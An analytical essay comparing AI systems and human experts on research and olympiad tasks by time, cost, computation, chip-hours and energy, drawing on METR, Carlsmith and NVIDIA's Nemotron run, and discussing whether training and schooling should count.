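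Jaffe and Sherburn measure how much chip time experts and models each need to reach the same score. If a model takes 20 hours to reach the score that the best expert has at the end of the 40 hours, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier, 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its runs cost about one-thirtieth as much as the experts'. Opus 5.5 refused to do one of the eight tasks, but excluding that task for everyone barely changed the result.

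The experts had some advantages. At least two of them attempted each task and only the best attempt counted, whereas a model's result is an average over six runs. The human baseline is therefore a best-of-n score with perfect selection. Jaffe and Sherburn also paid the experts to read up on their field for 4 to 16 hours before the timed work began. But the experts couldn't use AI to design experiments or interpret the results, as many researchers now would. The models could also write as many tokens as they liked, so only the budgets for experiments were matched.

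Jaffe and Sherburn suggest that the models could do substantially better if as much money were spent on them as on the experts. That may be right, but it is hard to spend that much without giving the models more hardware than the experts had. Thirty copies running in parallel, for example, would use 1,200 hours of chip time instead of 40.

Their results also show that the apparent speed of progress depends heavily on the measure. The best models' advantage has doubled every 3.0 months since December 2025 when measured by the chip time needed to reach a given score, but only every 14.6 months when measured by the final score relative to the expert's.

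*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) compared agents and people on ordinary work and found that agents took 88.3% less time on tasks that both completed successfully. The human workers charged an average of $24.79 per task, compared with $0.94 for an agent running GPT-4o and $2.39 for one running Claude Sonnet 4. These averages include tasks the agents failed. If an agent succeeds half the time, each success costs twice the average, plus the cost of checking which results are correct.

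METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is measured by how long people take, and the model's own time isn't counted. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the human times are averaged over successful attempts only, and that they are probably too long because the people tested know less about each task than someone who does that work every day. A review of the original research, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, adds that people had an eight-hour limit and the AI systems had none. An eight-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that a model matches a person who has eight hours, since the model may have taken ten minutes or two days.

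### Equal money

Money is a useful measure because it covers everything, including wages, chips and electricity. METR (2026) describes two ways to use it. The first compares scores at equal spending, and the second compares the spending needed to reach a given score. The second method works only if both sides can reach that score. For example, as far as anyone knows, no amount of money would have produced a perfect olympiad score from the public models of July 2025, because none of them could solve Problem 6.

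That situation seems common. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that agents usually either do a task more cheaply than people or can't do it at all. People keep improving their results as they spend more, whereas agents solve many problems for very little money and then stop improving. NVIDIA's olympiad run followed the same pattern, gaining no points after its first 100 minutes.

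The large searches of 2024 to 2026 were mostly attempts to raise that limit, and they sometimes worked. In late 2024, o3's large run on ARC-AGI solved more puzzles than its small run but cost far more than paying people, so the extra puzzles fell in Cunningham's gap. Within about 14 months, better models could solve them without costing more than people.

METR's *Expenditure horizon* (2026) plots performance against cost for humans and for agents, and looks for the budget at which the curves cross. Agents give better results for the money only below that budget. METR tried this on the NanoGPT speedrun, in which programmers compete to train a small language model as fast as possible. Human programmers have already made so many improvements that another 1% costs very roughly $2,500 in labour, so an agent is worth using there if it can find the next 1% for less. The Decoder's *METR introduces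 a new metric* calls the agents' early results underwhelming but says the newest models could change this.

Progress could depend on higher spending even as prices fall, because models can now do longer tasks. If the cost of a successful run grew faster than task length, models would look more capable each year while becoming worse value than a person. *AI's capability improvements*, an analysis of METR's data, found no sign of this. The ratio of AI cost to human cost hasn't risen from one leading model to the next, and it isn't higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even when the analysis limited an AI to one thirty-second of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

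This is good evidence that METR's trend doesn't come from ever larger searches. But the ratio includes only the runs that solved the task, so it leaves out the cost of failed runs and of recognising which runs succeeded.

That last step often costs more than the model does. *GDPval* (2025) estimated savings on 220 professional tasks under a simple procedure in which an expert asks a model for the work, reviews the result, asks again if it isn't good enough, and eventually does the task personally. The estimates showed potential savings in both time and money. Whether one more try is worthwhile comes down to a short calculation. Let w be the chance that the next output is good enough, h the cost of the expert doing the task, r the cost of reviewing an output, and m the cost of running the model. Another try pays only if

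w × h > m + r

Suppose a task would cost $400 in expert time, a review costs $50 and a model run costs $2. Another try is worth it if its chance of success is above 13%. Making the model free would lower this threshold only to 12.5%, because the review accounts for almost all of the cost of a try. This is best-of-n with a human verifier, and a method that makes thousands of cheap attempts is of little use here because an expert must read each one. The chance of success also tends to fall after each failure, since a task the model has already failed is more likely to be hard.

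In olympiad mathematics, machines are now clearly cheaper than people. In Cline's test, GPT-5.6 Sol's best run on the six problems of the 2026 olympiad cost $3.23 and got full marks. A tutor who charged $100 an hour would cost $900 for the nine hours of the contest. Even if Cline had needed 50 runs to get that result, 50 runs at that price would have cost about $160.

### Equal computation

Comparing humans and machines on computation requires a figure for the brain. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimates how much computing would be enough to do what a brain does, given the right software, rather than counting anything that happens in the brain. His central figure is about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and values from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ are also plausible. He consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation, as he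 explains in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*.

For the machine side, NVIDIA's olympiad run is the best example because NVIDIA published the details. A language model performs about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, for every parameter it uses on a token. Nemotron uses 55 billion parameters per token and wrote 2.31 billion tokens, so the total is

2 × 55 billion × 2.31 billion ≈ 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations

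A contestant works for nine hours, or 32,400 seconds. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, that is 3.2 × 10¹⁹ operations, so the run used about as much computation as eight contestants. With the low estimate for the brain, the run equals about 800 contestants, more than the 666 students who took part. With the high estimate, it equals 0.08 of a contestant, or one student working for 42 minutes.

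With the central estimate, NVIDIA's search looks rather poor when compared on equal computation. It scored 30 points, while the four US students would have scored 39 by pooling their work, using half as much computation. With the high estimate, the search looks extraordinary. Any claim that such a system "used more thinking" than a person therefore depends on a number that is uncertain by a factor of 10,000.

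Single attempts are less sensitive to this. Claude Opus 5 got full marks with at most about 1.5 million tokens. If it uses ten times as many parameters per token as Nemotron, the attempt took at most about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ operations, which one brain would perform in 28 minutes at the central estimate. Opus 5 would have used more computation than a contestant only if the brain performs fewer than about 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, or if the model is much larger than assumed here.

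### One search in contestants

Counting operations also leaves out a lot of idle hardware. NVIDIA's run took 4,785 chip-hours, and each chip averaged about 1.5 × 10¹³ operations per second, though these chips can do more than 10¹⁵. When generating text, a chip spends much of its time fetching the model's parameters from memory. If one chip-hour counts as one brain-hour, because both can do around 10¹⁵ operations per second, the run equaled about 530 contestants instead of eight.

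The gap is widest for energy. A human brain uses about 20 watts, or 0.18 kilowatt-hours over nine hours. NVIDIA doesn't report how much electricity its run used, but a chip of this kind might draw between one and two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The run would then have used 4.8 to 9.6 megawatt-hours. Counting the student's whole body, at about 100 watts, would make the ratio of the run's energy use to the student's five times smaller.

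For each resource, the table shows how many contestants would together use as much as the same run did. The money row uses assumed rates of $4 per chip-hour and $100 per person-hour.

| Resource | NVIDIA's run | One contestant | Contestants per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time on the clock | 9 hours | 9 hours | 1 |
| Operations performed | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 3.2 × 10¹⁹ | 8 (range 0.08 to 800) |
| Money | $19,000 | $900 | 21 |
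| Chip-hours or brain-hours | 4,785 | 9 | 530 |
| Energy | 4.8 to 9.6 MWh | 0.18 kWh | 27,000 to 53,000 |

Measured by time, NVIDIA's system did about as well as the average of the four US students, scoring 30 points against their 30.75. Measured by money, chip-hours and energy, it had the budget of a large group of contestants but did worse than four contestants pooled together. This second comparison is a little unfair to the system, which could have stopped after 100 minutes with the same score and about a third of the chip-hours. Even then, it would have been well behind on all three measures.

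Cheap single attempts use an amount of energy much closer to a person's. DeepSeek V4 Flash's best run on the whole contest cost Cline 12 cents and scored 30 according to AI graders. The model is small by current standards, using about 13 billion parameters per token. If the price covered the electricity, at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the run used at most 1.2 kilowatt-hours, about seven times as much as a student's brain. Most of the price presumably went toward hardware, so the actual figure could well be close to the brain's. The same calculation gives an upper limit of 32 kilowatt-hours for GPT-5.6 Sol's perfect score, but this limit is less informative because OpenAI's prices probably include a larger margin.

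### Should training count?

All of these figures count only the work done after the problem arrives. They leave out the earlier preparation of the model and the student, which for the model is much the larger part. Moshkov and colleagues give enough detail to estimate one stage of Nemotron's preparation, in which it learned from worked examples. This stage took 1,300 steps, each on 64 sequences of up to 426,000 tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, compared with two for running the model, so the stage used up to about 1.2 × 10²² operations, about 45 times as many as the contest run. A second stage, reinforcement learning, used 1,088 chips at a time, which would match the chip-hours of the whole contest in less than four and a half hours.

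The original training of the base model took far more computation still. If the model learned from 10 trillion tokens, a normal amount for a large model, its training took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, roughly 13,000 times as many as one contest run.

But the student had preparation too. A 17-year-old's brain has been running for about 540 million seconds, which at the central estimate comes to 5 × 10²³ operations. On these assumptions, training the base model took about as much computation as six teenagers' brains had done in their whole lives. The low estimate for the brain raises that number to 600 teenagers, and the high estimate lowers it to less than a tenth of one. Most of a teenager's life and most of the text that a general model learns from have nothing to do with mathematics.

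Human contestants still need far less training material than the model. Nemotron's worked examples alone covered 15,818 olympiad-style problems, with an average of 26 examples for each. That is about 400,000 solutions, marked proofs and corrections, more than any contestant has read. People learn much more from the same experience, and comparing the two on equal budgets during the contest doesn't measure that difference.

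People sometimes count evolution on the human side, since it shaped the brain that the student was born with. Nobody can estimate with any confidence how much computation evolution used. That computation also may not belong only on the student's side, because language models learn from text written by people whose brains evolved too. Counting evolution adds an enormous, unknown number to both sides, so it doesn't help to compare them.

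The cost of one more answer should exclude both a model's training and a person's schooling, because both are already paid for. But AlphaProof trained on variations of each olympiad problem after receiving it, so that computing belongs in its contest budget with the rest of its search. The cost of creating an ability should include both training and schooling, and then it matters how many people share that cost. A company that spends $1 billion on a model and sells ten billion answers has to recover 10 cents from each. It can also start a second copy of the model within minutes, whereas educating a second gold medallist takes another 17 years, and each medallist can sit only one exam at a time.
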